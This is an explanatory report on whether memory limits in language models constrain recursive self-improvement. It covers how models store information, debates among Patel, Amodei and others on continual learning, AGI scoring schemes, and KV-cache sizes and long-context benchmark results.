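# Whether memory limits constrain recursive self-improvement in AI systems

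## What are memory and self-improvement in an AI system?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which improvements to an AI system make it better at producing further improvements, in itself or in its successors. This requires some form of memory, because improvements can accumulate only if something from each round survives into the next. Most current AI systems are built on large language models, which learn from text to predict text and store information very differently from a human researcher. Whether the ways they store information limit recursive self-improvement is disputed.

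In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". He thought computers of his day could already store as many statements as a person learns in a lifetime, but that finding the right one at the right moment would be much harder. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described self-improvement mathematically as a theoretical program that rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

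### How a language model learns and runs

A language model is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations, and its weights are the numbers that these operations use. It reads and writes tokens, units of text somewhat shorter than an English word on average. During training the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a loss,

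L(θ) = −Σ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ; θ),

where θ stands for the weights and the x's for the tokens. The loss is small when the network gave high probability to the tokens that really came next. After each batch of text the program moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), with η setting the size of the step. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text (pretraining), go on to shorter rounds of training on chosen answers and tasks (post-training), and then normally leave the weights alone.

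Running the model involves no such steps, so θ stays the same. The surrounding software feeds in some text, and the network returns probabilities for the next token. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of memory in brains and machines, describes language models as natively stateless, meaning that each run is independent of the ones before. A chatbot can refer to something from ten minutes ago only because the software sends the earlier turns along with each new message.

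### Three places to keep information

Training stores grammar, facts and programming habits in the weights, and the model uses them at every token without looking anything up. But nobody can point to the weight that holds a given fact. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), another survey, describes memory in the weights as hard to audit, hard to delete from and expensive to update, and gives this as the reason most deployed systems keep their memories outside the weights.

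The context window is the text, measured in tokens, that a model can take into account at once, and it is the closest thing the model has to working memory. The model can use new text in the window immediately, without training, and has the exact wording to work from. The window's size is limited, partly because the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token in the context, takes up more memory on the chip as the text grows. To stay within the limit, software can use compaction, which replaces a long working history with a shorter summary. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says in its documentation that compaction lets work continue with little loss of performance. But Yang (2026), in a dissertation defence at Stanford, gives an example in which, after a hundred turns and a compaction, the model can no longer tell whether a subject came up in turn 20.

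External memory consists of notes, files, code or databases outside the model that it can write to and read from. Retrieval selects which items from this store go into the context. The store can be any size, but only the retrieved items affect the model's output. In one of Yang's tests, Llama-3-8B, a small open model, answered multiple-choice questions about 265 specialised books and articles. It got 39.5% right from its weights alone and 60.4% when it also had access to the texts, with no change to its weights.

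*Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a large store and a good search tool are not enough for a memory system to work. The system also needs a way to decide what to record, when to revise it, which of two conflicting entries to believe and what to delete.

| Place | How information gets in | How fast | How long it lasts | How the model reads it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
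| Weights | A training run changes the numbers | Slowly: from minutes for a small adjustment to months for a new model | Until further training alters or overwrites it | Automatically, at every token, with no lookup |
| Context window | Software or the model adds tokens | At once | Until the session ends or compaction removes it | Directly, from the tokens themselves |
| External memory | The model or its software writes a file or a database entry | In seconds or less | Until something deletes or overwrites it | Through retrieval, which copies it into the context |

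The categories in these rows overlap somewhat. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory that changes only in training from memory that also changes while the model runs. Several recent designs of the second kind adjust some of their own weights as they process text. The table is still a fair description of the systems in ordinary use.

An agent is a language model that repeatedly looks at files or results, takes an action such as running code, and looks at what happened. The harness is the software around the model that manages its tools, memory, context and checks. Anthropic built a harness for long programming jobs in which one agent splits the job into a task list, and a second completes one feature at a time and leaves files for the next session. Much of such a harness exists to make up for the model's poor memory. Anthropic's *Scaling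 Managed Agents* warns that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve.

Continual learning means acquiring lasting knowledge and skills from new experience without losing old ones. People do it all the time. A language model with fixed weights can do it only through its notes, if at all. Training the weights further risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it learns new material. Whether recursive self-improvement needs continual learning in the weights is one of the main points in dispute. Yang settles it by definition, counting a system as continually self-improving only if it keeps acquiring knowledge in its weights. This excludes an agent with frozen weights and excellent notes, however much it achieves. This report uses a broader definition in order to leave the question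 open.

### An example: two hundred experiments

Suppose an agent spends a month trying to improve the training recipe for a small language model. In each experiment, it changes the training script, runs it for a fixed time, and keeps the change if the score improves. It completes 200 experiments, about one every three and a half hours.

In experiment 12, on the second day, the agent switches off gradient clipping, a cap on how far any one batch of text can move the weights. The loss jumps at step 3,000 but recovers, and the final score hardly changes, so the agent restores the cap. In experiment 180, near the end of the month, the agent tries a new optimiser, the rule that turns the loss into changes in the weights. The loss jumps at step 3,000 again, but this time the final score is bad.

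Experiments 12 and 180 tested unrelated changes, yet both produced a jump at exactly the same step. Every run reads the training text in the same order, so the likely cause is a damaged stretch of text at that point, whose effect the cap hid in all the runs between. The new optimiser may be perfectly good, even though experiment 180 alone is evidence against it. To see this, the agent must have in front of it a detail from experiment 12 that looked worthless at the time.

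To rely on the context window alone, the agent has to keep the log of experiment 12 in it for almost the whole month. At an assumed 20,000 tokens per experiment, the record from experiment 12 to experiment 180 comes to about 3.4 million tokens. Liang and colleagues report that the largest windows hold millions of tokens, so the record might just fit, but processing it would take a lot of computation. If it does not fit, the agent depends on compaction, and the summary has to keep the step at which the loss jumped. A summary such as "Clipping off, no change in score, reverted" would be sensible but useless here, because it omits that step.

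External memory can hold everything, including the raw log. The difficulty is the one Good described, that during experiment 180 the agent has to search for the right thing. If it searches for earlier work on optimisers, it will miss a note on gradient clipping. Searching for jumps in the loss at step 3,000 will find the note, but only if someone wrote the step down.

Storing the detail in the weights would mean training the agent's own model on its records throughout the month, until it had learned about the jump at step 3,000. That would be difficult because Experiment 12 happened only once and the jump is recorded in a single line of one log. Yang contrasts linear algebra, which appears in a model's training data in textbooks, lecture notes, forum answers and code, with a new codebase, which barely appears there and which the model has therefore learned poorly.

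The example is invented, but Yang and collaborators built something close to it. Their automated researcher proposes changes to training code, runs them on graphics chips, and keeps a bank of all past ideas. It combines the best of these and also looks for new ideas that depart from them. On a mathematical reasoning task, it raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for a human expert. On a pretraining task, it cut the time needed to reach a target loss from 36.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record was 2.1 minutes. So a bank of past results can help a system improve considerably, yet on one of these tasks the system remained far behind people. In Yang's outline, each entry in the bank pairs an idea with its score, so Experiment 12 would have been recorded as a change that made no difference.

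### Three loops with one name

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" for processes that differ a good deal in what improves and where the improvement is stored. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 recent papers partly by these differences. Three loops matter for the question of memory.

In the harness loop, a fixed model rewrites its own notes, tools or surrounding software. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a practical descendant of Schmidhuber's idea, keeps an archive of changes to its own code and tests each one on programming benchmarks instead of requiring a proof. A better answer is lost when the task ends, as Chen and colleagues note, but changes to the harness can accumulate indefinitely. Because the weights never change, all of the improvement is stored in external memory. In the example, the agent would end the month with a better notebook and better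 tools but the same model.

In the successor loop, a model helps train the next one by writing its training data or grading its answers, and the improvement ends up in the new model's weights. Some useful knowledge may not be passed on. Chen and colleagues describe a failure called "scientific amnesia", in which a company trains a model in repeated campaigns and the model keeps the behaviours it learned, but no knowledge accumulates about how to run the next campaign. A successor trained with the agent's final recipe would benefit from that recipe but contain no record of why experiment 180 failed.

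The largest loop is the laboratory loop, in which an organisation's AI systems do most of the research, from choosing questions to training the next generation. No laboratory has reached this point. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, while the choice of research directions remained a bottleneck. A laboratory's memory is spread across code repositories, experiment logs, many agents and, for now, its staff. The share held by staff shrinks as AI systems take over more of the research.

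Repetition alone does not make any of these recursive. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) requires that gains strengthen the capacity to produce later gains, and finds that existing systems have managed this only in limited settings, with no reliable acceleration so far. An agent that tries 200 changes in random order and keeps the best has optimised a script without getting better at choosing changes. If its first 100 experiments help it choose the second 100 better, the process is at least beginning to be recursive, and the agent needs some form of memory to carry forward what it learned.

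### What "constrain" can mean

The claim that memory limits constrain self-improvement can mean three things, with very different implications. Suppose each round of a self-improvement loop takes time T and multiplies a system's research ability by 1 + g. After time t, its ability has grown by a factor of (1 + g)^(t/T).

Memory limits may stop the loop, so that g falls to zero after some number of rounds because new gains depend on earlier results that the system can no longer use. The agent in the example rejects every optimiser that is sensitive to the damaged text, never identifies the cause, and stays at the same score however long it runs.

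Memory may instead slow each round by some factor k, so that T becomes kT. Growth continues, but each level of ability takes k times as long to reach. If the agent needs 40 extra experiments to rediscover the damaged text, it runs 240 instead of 200, and k is 1.2. That would hardly change a forecast, but a k of 20 would turn one year into twenty, which for many practical purposes is equivalent to stopping, at least until better memory lowers k.

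The remaining possibility is that memory affects only how the system improves. For example, if a harness scans the training text for damage before each run, the system can make sense of experiment 180 without remembering experiment 12. In this case, g and T stay roughly the same, and the system improves through better tools, more frequent retraining or repeating old experiments using few resources.

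Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for another. An agent's poor score on a recall test, for example, is compatible with all three. Evidence that a memory limit stops self-improvement would be progress that levels off, stays level as rounds and computing power increase, and resumes when the system gets better memory. Measuring a slowdown would require timing the same work with and without the better memory. A limit may also block only some improvements. Schmidhuber's machine, which has limited time and storage, cannot make improvements whose usefulness it cannot prove within those limits, but it can still make the others. The effect can also differ between self-improvement loops. A laboratory may be able to work around a limit that stops an agent with fixed weights, by training the missing knowledge into the next model.

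## Why is memory called the bottleneck, and who disagrees?

People who call memory the main bottleneck in AI are mostly thinking of ordinary office work, and less of AI research. The best-known version of the argument comes from Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast. In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he described spending over a hundred hours on tools to help him produce the show. Language models cleaned up transcripts, picked clips to post and drafted passages of essays with him, and he rated their work five out of ten. A new human editor might start no higher but would improve with correction over the following months, while the models did not improve from one session to the next.

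### Why notes may not replace practice

Patel compares teaching a language model to teaching the saxophone. A child learns by playing, listening and adjusting. Suppose the teacher instead sent each pupil away at the first mistake and gave notes on what went wrong to another pupil who had never played. Patel thinks nobody would learn this way, however good the notes became. Yet users can do little else to teach a language model, because they can change only the text it receives.

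The analogy is a little unfair because every pupil in it is a beginner. A language model has already had a lot of training, so it is more like an experienced musician reading notes on how a particular band likes to play. Such notes can be quite useful, though they will leave some things out.

Patel does find that models learn within a session. When he writes an essay with one, its first few suggestions are bad, but after he rewrites a paragraph and explains why, the next suggestion is often good. The model loses all of this when the session ends. Compaction saves some of it, but he reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid an improvement they had made together because the summary omitted the reason for it. This is the same failure as in the experiment 12 example, but in ordinary use. He expects summaries to work even less well outside software, where less of the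 work is text.

Developers can also train a model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results. But someone has to build a practice environment for each small part of the job, and Patel's editors became good without such environments. He estimated that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, had told him that even if progress stalled, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years.

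Several prominent researchers share Patel's concern that something is missing, but they disagree about how hard it will be to supply. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI news site Transformer, reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel on the podcast. The article compares a chatbot that keeps notes on its users to the amnesiac hero of the film *Memento*, who tattoos clues on his body. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI founder, expects a major change in the algorithms behind language models, and thinks continual learning is "three or four or five" big papers away. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded a laboratory to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he thinks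 language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, but also that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable".

### A test on which GPT-5 scored zero

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure what AI systems still lack. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human abilities, each worth 10 points, so AGI means a score of 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. Three of the ten abilities concern memory.

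| Ability | Examples of what the tests ask | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Sort a short list of nonsense words; compare two tunes; answer questions about a film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term storage | In a new session, recall a phone number or apply a procedure taught earlier | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term retrieval | List uses for a pencil in a minute; avoid inventing facts, without searching | 4 | 4 |

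GPT-5 earned full marks for working memory in text, and the points it lost were for sound and images. The text items are short, so they don't show how well a model would handle a month of logs. On retrieval, which here means recalling knowledge from the weights rather than fetching notes from a file, both models earned 4 of the 6 points for fluency and none of the 4 for accuracy. To earn the accuracy points, a model must give wrong answers to fewer than 5% of a set of factual questions.

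In tests of long-term storage, a model might see a phone number, read a 3,000-word story or learn a named cipher. After the equivalent of 48 hours of other experience, it has to repeat the number, answer questions about the story or use the cipher in a new session, without external tools. With fixed weights, an empty context window and presumably no notes file, GPT-4 and GPT-5 had nowhere to keep the information, so they could hardly have scored above zero. A much more capable model of the same design would also score zero.

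A notes file would make recalling the phone number trivial. Hendrycks and colleagues would call that a "capability contortion", in which a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another. Their main example is using a very large context window in place of long-term storage, as when programmers load a whole codebase into it. They regard this as expensive and inefficient, and think it fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Searching a database is another contortion, because it supplies facts but gives the model no lasting memory of its own experience. They suggest a real solution might be a small set of extra weights that the system keeps adjusting as it works.

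People taking a memory test cannot use notes either, so the rule makes sense for comparing a model's memory with a person's. It is less helpful for predicting what an AI system can accomplish, since scientists use notebooks in their work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a critique of competing definitions of AGI, treats whether memory and tools are comparable between people and machines as an open question.

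There is also the matter of how much one zero should count. In an ordinary average it costs a system 10 points out of 100. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a severe weakness should cost more, because abilities depend on each other. He combines the ten scores s₁, …, s₁₀, each now out of 100, with the formula

Mₚ = ((1/10) Σ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more, and at p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. Averaging Mₚ over p from −1 to 1 reduces GPT-5's score from 58%, Fourati's starting figure, to 24%. He also simulates a model identical to GPT-5 except that its storage score is 30 instead of 0. The higher storage score adds only three points to the ordinary average, but on the published scores it would raise the geometric mean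 from 16% to about 55%.

This shows how much the importance of memory depends on the formula. Fourati assumes that a weak ability holds back the others, and does not test whether GPT-5 fails at particular tasks for lack of storage. The 16% is also partly an artefact of how he handles zeros. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so he replaces it with a tiny positive number, and a different number would give a different result.

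The website where Hendrycks and colleagues publish results for their definition gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, not for any 2026 model. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) sort the missing abilities by the kind of progress each one needs. They think ordinary engineering will probably fix the problems with vision, sound, speed and invented facts. They think only long-term storage needs a breakthrough, and they expect one about the size of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, well short of a new paradigm. Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. So it is possible to consider memory the biggest obstacle and still expect it to be solved within a few years.

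### The case that present methods are enough

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks AI may not need to learn on the job at all. In Patel's early 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he argued that people have to learn on the job partly because they start out knowing so little, whereas a model's broad training has already taught it more than he knows about samurai, baseball and electronics. He thinks this breadth alone might eventually make models better than people at everything.

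The model can use its context window to learn what its training did not cover. Amodei compares this to a person learning on the job, though he describes it as somewhat weaker and shorter-lived. He says a million tokens can correspond to days of human learning. In the earlier example, where each experiment takes 20,000 tokens, a million tokens would hold 50 experiments, or about a week of the agent's work.

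He also rejects the idea that machine learning should follow the stages of a human life. A newborn's brain already has structure from evolution, while a language model starts from random numbers, so he places pretraining somewhere between evolution and human learning, and learning in the context window somewhere between a person's long-term and short-term learning. If that is right, a model may not need an exact counterpart to six months' experience in a job, because the other stages may provide the same learning.

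Amodei thinks broad training and learning in context "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, but says he does not know for sure. He is more confident that they will get most of the way there and produce trillions of dollars in revenue. He runs Anthropic, which sells these models, so he has an interest in that conclusion. Anthropic is also working on continual learning. He sees a good chance of solving it within a year or two, possibly just by making contexts longer, which he considers an engineering problem.

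Patel asked how this would work for a video editor, who spends months learning what Patel and his audience like. Amodei replied that an AI could read the history of past edits, watch earlier interviews, read viewers' comments and question the staff. He saw reliable computer use, not memory, as the obstacle. Patel was not persuaded, because he still had no way to help a model improve at the job over time. But he now rated models at perhaps seven out of ten for picking clips, one of the tasks he had rated at five the previous June. These are rough personal ratings, but they suggest that the models had improved at his work without learning anything from him.

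Others go further than Amodei. Transformer quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that models could transform the world without continual learning, even at roughly their present level.

### Code as external memory

Amodei's best evidence comes from programming. He said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code themselves, and that users of Claude Code rarely complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company. Patel replied that programming is an unusual job because a codebase is already an external memory, where earlier workers have recorded their decisions in a form the model can read. He doubted that many other jobs have anything like it.

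Amodei took this as support for his own view, arguing that if reading the codebase is enough, the model has learned in minutes what takes a new employee six months. Both points can be true. Programming shows that context can stand in for experience when the experience is in writing. How much this helps in other jobs depends on how much of the work people have written down or could write down.

Even in programming, the size of the benefit was uncertain. Patel cited a trial by the evaluation group METR in which experienced developers felt faster with AI tools but were less productive. Amodei said the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable, but his estimate of them was modest. He thought coding models were speeding up the company's overall progress by 15–20%, and at 20% a year's progress takes ten months. He put the speedup six months earlier at perhaps 5%.

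### Does the argument apply to AI research?

Patel's evidence comes mainly from podcast production, and a bottleneck for the whole economy isn't necessarily one for AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Recursive AI" separately from AGI, as a system that can carry out all of AI research and development by itself and produce markedly better successors. They say it could arrive before or after AGI, so by their definitions a system might improve itself recursively while still failing the storage tests.

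AI research is similar to programming in many ways. Training scripts, logs and published papers are text, and many experiments produce a number that shows whether they worked. Other knowledge is harder to write down, such as a sense of which idea deserves scarce computing time or when a surprising result is probably a bug. A researcher may distrust a benchmark because of a problem two years ago that they never recorded. A laboratory can ask its staff to write more down, but, as with step 3,000, they may not know in advance what will matter.

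Models already do some AI research. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Los Angeles Times, September 2026) reported Anthropic's statement that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. Anthropic uses "leading" to mean that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. If Claude's weights stay fixed while it works, as is normal, a lack of continual learning has not kept AI out of AI research. But the figure is Anthropic's own, and people may still supply much of the unwritten judgement, since they write the prompts and supervise the work. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the newspaper that past attempts to have models improve other models had brought minor gains and no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute and strongly opposes such efforts,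 thinks the companies are now much closer to leaps of that kind.

In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel doubts that laboratories could get round the problem by training a superhuman AI researcher with present methods, then running a million copies to work out how machines can learn like people. He finds it very implausible that a system without a child's basic ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. Laboratories also pay for practice environments that teach models to use Excel or a web browser, which he thinks would be pointless if they expected models to pick up such skills on the job soon.

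That inference is weaker than it looks, because a company can sell a model that uses Excel well this year, whatever it expects to build in two years' time. Another explanation, from Amodei, is that Anthropic trains on many tasks so that the model will generalise to new ones, as happened when developers began pretraining on text from all over the internet.

Another of Patel's arguments is stronger for the wider economy than for AI companies. He describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn this. Patel replies that no one will build a separate training process for how one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task. But an AI company already has the training equipment and staff, and would profit enormously from automating its own research, so it may find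 custom training worthwhile for tasks where a biology laboratory would not.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher who replied to the June essay, thinks reinforcement learning could work much like human learning, in which people notice that something went well or badly and adjust. In his view, current models do this worse because they judge their own work less reliably and have lower sample efficiency, meaning that they learn less from each experience. He regards both as differences of degree that developers are already reducing. Models should find it easier to judge their own work in AI research, at least where an experiment produces a clear score. Greenblatt expects AI companies to make up for poor sample efficiency with more computing power and data, and to automate AI research fully before any model learns on the job as efficiently as the best people.

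A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research accelerates rapidly, also replied to the essay. He thought AI would learn flexibly on the job by 2028 because superhuman programmers would speed up the necessary research. Until then, he thought, developers could retrain a model on new work every week, and eventually every day. This answers Patel only if systems that cannot yet learn on the job can greatly speed up research, which Patel doubts. If Patel is right, progress towards human-like learning stalls or depends on people, whereas if Greenblatt is right, the same limit makes each round of improvement more expensive but doesn't stop it.

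### What would follow from solving it

Patel expects very rapid gains once AI can learn continually, even without a software intelligence explosion, in which AI-made software improvements accelerate progress without matching growth in hardware. Copies of one model could work in every kind of job and pool what they learned, which no human workforce can do. He wrote in June 2025 that such a system might become superintelligent quite quickly, with no further improvement in its algorithms. This would not necessarily be recursive self-improvement, because learning a job such as accountancy does not make a model better at learning, although learning AI research might.

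Greenblatt supports the idea with a calculation. He estimates that a human brain performs roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon, more than 3,000 times as many. If a machine could learn as efficiently as the best people with the same amount of computation, existing hardware would be enough to produce vastly superhuman systems almost immediately. But he concludes that machine learning will either remain less efficient than that or need more computation per experience, which would slow the gains.

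By December, Patel expected a more gradual change. He compared continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers are still improving. He expected rival companies to copy the first successful version quickly, and he expected diminishing returns, because the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand much less. He also predicted that by 2030 laboratories would have made significant progress on continual learning and he would still be saying that something else was missing, so he does not expect memory to be the last bottleneck.

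### The predictions so far

| Who | When | Prediction | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic | By January 2026 | Continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" | 2026 |
| Patel | December 2025 | A laboratory will probably release something it calls continual learning | 2026 |
| Amodei | Early 2026 | A good chance of solving continual learning | Within a year or two |
| An author of *AI 2027* | After the June 2025 essay | Even odds of human-like learning on the job | End of 2028 |
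| Khoja | October 2025 | Even odds of a released model scoring above 95 on the AGI test | End of 2028 |
| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds of human-like learning in any white-collar job | 2032 |

Only the first two predictions have 2026 deadlines. In early October, Douglas's prediction, as Transformer reports it, still had almost three months left. If a satisfying solution has to change a model's weights while the model is in use, ordinary products did not yet have one. Someone satisfied with good notes and frequent retraining might judge differently, since Douglas's wording sets no test. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, proposes a demanding test. He told Transformer that to learn at a human level, a system would have to gather its own training data from new experience, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and absorb the result without overwriting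 what it had already learned. Patel's prediction for 2026 is much easier to fulfil, because a company could do so through its choice of product name. He thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

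## How much can a model hold in its context?

In the earlier example, the agent produced about 3.4 million tokens between experiment 12 and experiment 180. To use that record directly, a model needs enough chip memory to hold it. It must also find the one line about step 3,000, which it can fail to do even when the whole record fits.

### Attention and the KV cache

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks in which each layer combines information from different tokens through an operation called attention. The layer first computes three lists of numbers for every token, called its query, key and value. Roughly, the query encodes what information would be useful at that point in the text, the key encodes what kind of information the token offers, and the value holds the information itself.

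To process a new token, the layer compares its query q with the key kᵢ of every token so far. Each comparison gives a score sᵢ, which the layer converts into a weight wᵢ. The output is the average of the values vᵢ, using those weights:

sᵢ = (q · kᵢ)/√d,  wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),  output = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ,

where d is the length of each key. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the output mostly reflects the first one. A layer makes many such comparisons in parallel, with different queries, in units called heads.

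A token's keys and values don't depend on later tokens, so the software computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. The model fills the cache while it reads its input (prefill) and adds to it with each token it writes (decoding). Without the cache, the model would have to process the whole text again for every new token.

Even with the cache, reading n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons per head in every layer, so a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes this growth as a prohibitive bottleneck for very long contexts. The cache itself grows only in proportion to the text:

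bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per value × tokens.

Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension (d in the formula above) of 128, and normally stores each number in 2 bytes. Each token therefore takes up 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, in the cache. The first 2 is there because the cache stores both keys and values.

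At that rate, a million tokens would take 328 GB, more than twice the 140 GB that the model's weights occupy. Llama's context window is limited to 128,000 tokens, which take 42 GB. The 3.4 million tokens in the example would take 1.1 TB. Notes on disk need far less space, since a million tokens stored as plain text take about 4 MB.

### A cache of 890 bytes per token

Developers have found ways to store much less. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, with a million-token window and a cache of 890 bytes per token. The cache for a full window takes 0.89 GB.

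Most of the saving comes from storing fewer entries. In Llama, each of the 80 layers stores 4,096 bytes for every token. V4.1-Flash has 40 layers, but only four of them compute entries that cover the whole context, and nearly all the others reuse those entries. Three of the four merge every two tokens into one entry and the fourth stores one entry per token, so the model stores 3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5 entries per token.

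The entries are smaller too. Each has 512 numbers that serve as both key and value, and at 4 bits per number, plus some scaling factors, they take 288 bytes. A shorter key, used for searching, takes another 68. The two models therefore compare like this:

Llama 3.1 70B: 80 × 4,096 = 327,680 bytes per token

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: 2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes per token

Every layer also stores the last 128 tokens separately, but this takes the same amount of memory however long the text is. DeepSeek's first model needed 437 times as much memory per token as V4.1-Flash. V4-Flash, from earlier in 2026, needed about four times as much as V4.1-Flash.

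V4.1-Flash also saves computation by using sparse attention. For each new token, a small component called an indexer scores the stored entries, and the layer applies full attention only to the 512 highest-scoring entries and the last 128 tokens. Many layers skip the scoring and reuse an earlier layer's selection. As a result, generating a token with a million tokens of context takes only about a quarter more computation than with 4,000.

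This puts a retrieval step inside the model. Standard attention gives the line about step 3,000 some weight, however small, but with sparse attention the line has no direct effect on a layer if the indexer ranks it 513th. DeepSeek says it saw no systematic loss of ability in its own evaluations, but accepts that wrong selections could cause failures in untested cases.

On LongBench-V2, a set of questions about long documents, V4.1-Flash scored 45.2% before post-training and V4-Flash scored 44.7%, so V4.1-Flash's smaller cache did not obviously hurt its score. But V4.1-Flash also has nearly twice as many weights and trained on more data, which could hide some damage from the compression.

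### How much of the window can a model use?

Developers advertise how many tokens a model accepts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes this number from the usable window, which depends on the task. Its author once put guidance in a model's instructions. Twenty turns later, the guidance was still in the window, but the model's reasoning showed no sign of it.

Older models had much smaller effective context windows than advertised. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2024 test of 17 models with advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, in which only about half performed satisfactorily at that length. On LongSWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 29% with 32,000 tokens of context and 3% with 256,000. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites evidence that Llama 3.1 70B effectively used about 64,000 of its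 128,000 tokens.

The attention formula suggests one reason. Suppose the token that matters has a score of 10 and all the others have a score of 0. It gets 96% of the weight among a thousand other tokens but only 2% among a million, because the many small weights add up. A model trained on long texts might learn to raise the score to about 17, which would restore the 96%. This dilution is unlikely to be the only cause. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that models do worse with longer input even when they retrieve the relevant information perfectly.

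More recent models also lose accuracy as the context gets longer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 11 models on questions about collections of documents, at 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. Accuracy fell by an average of 23.9 percentage points between the shortest length and the longest. Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B lost the least, at 11.2 points. GLM 4.6 scored 37.7% at 200,000 tokens, lower than the far smaller Llama 3.2 3B scored at 32,000. GLM 4.6 also invented answers to nearly three-quarters of the questions about things that did not exist.

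The decline can be sudden. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), GLM 4.6's score fell from 70.9% at 128,000 tokens to 26.6% at 200,000, although it officially supports both lengths. The two studies differ by 11 points on the same model at the same length, so the exact scores depend a good deal on the test. In both, models find it harder to combine facts from several documents than to extract a fact from one. To combine them, a model has to find every relevant passage, read each correctly and put the results together, and a mistake at any stage can make the answer wrong.

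The best evidence at a million tokens comes from *DeepSeek-V4*, which tested DeepSeek's model and two competitors on the MRCR and CorpusQA benchmarks. In MRCR, the model has to find a particular passage among similar ones in a very long conversation. In CorpusQA, it answers questions about a large collection of documents, a task DeepSeek considers closer to real use.

| Model | MRCR, 1 million tokens | CorpusQA, 1 million tokens |
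|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, maximum reasoning | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.3 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no reasoning | 44.7 | 35.6 |

The 2024 results gave little reason to expect a score of 92.9 at a million tokens, and models released later in 2026 may do better. DeepSeek ran the tests itself, but its model scored below Claude on both, so it probably didn't choose them to make its own model look good. V4-Pro's scores nearly double when it reasons before answering, so a model's usable window depends partly on how much computation it spends on each question.

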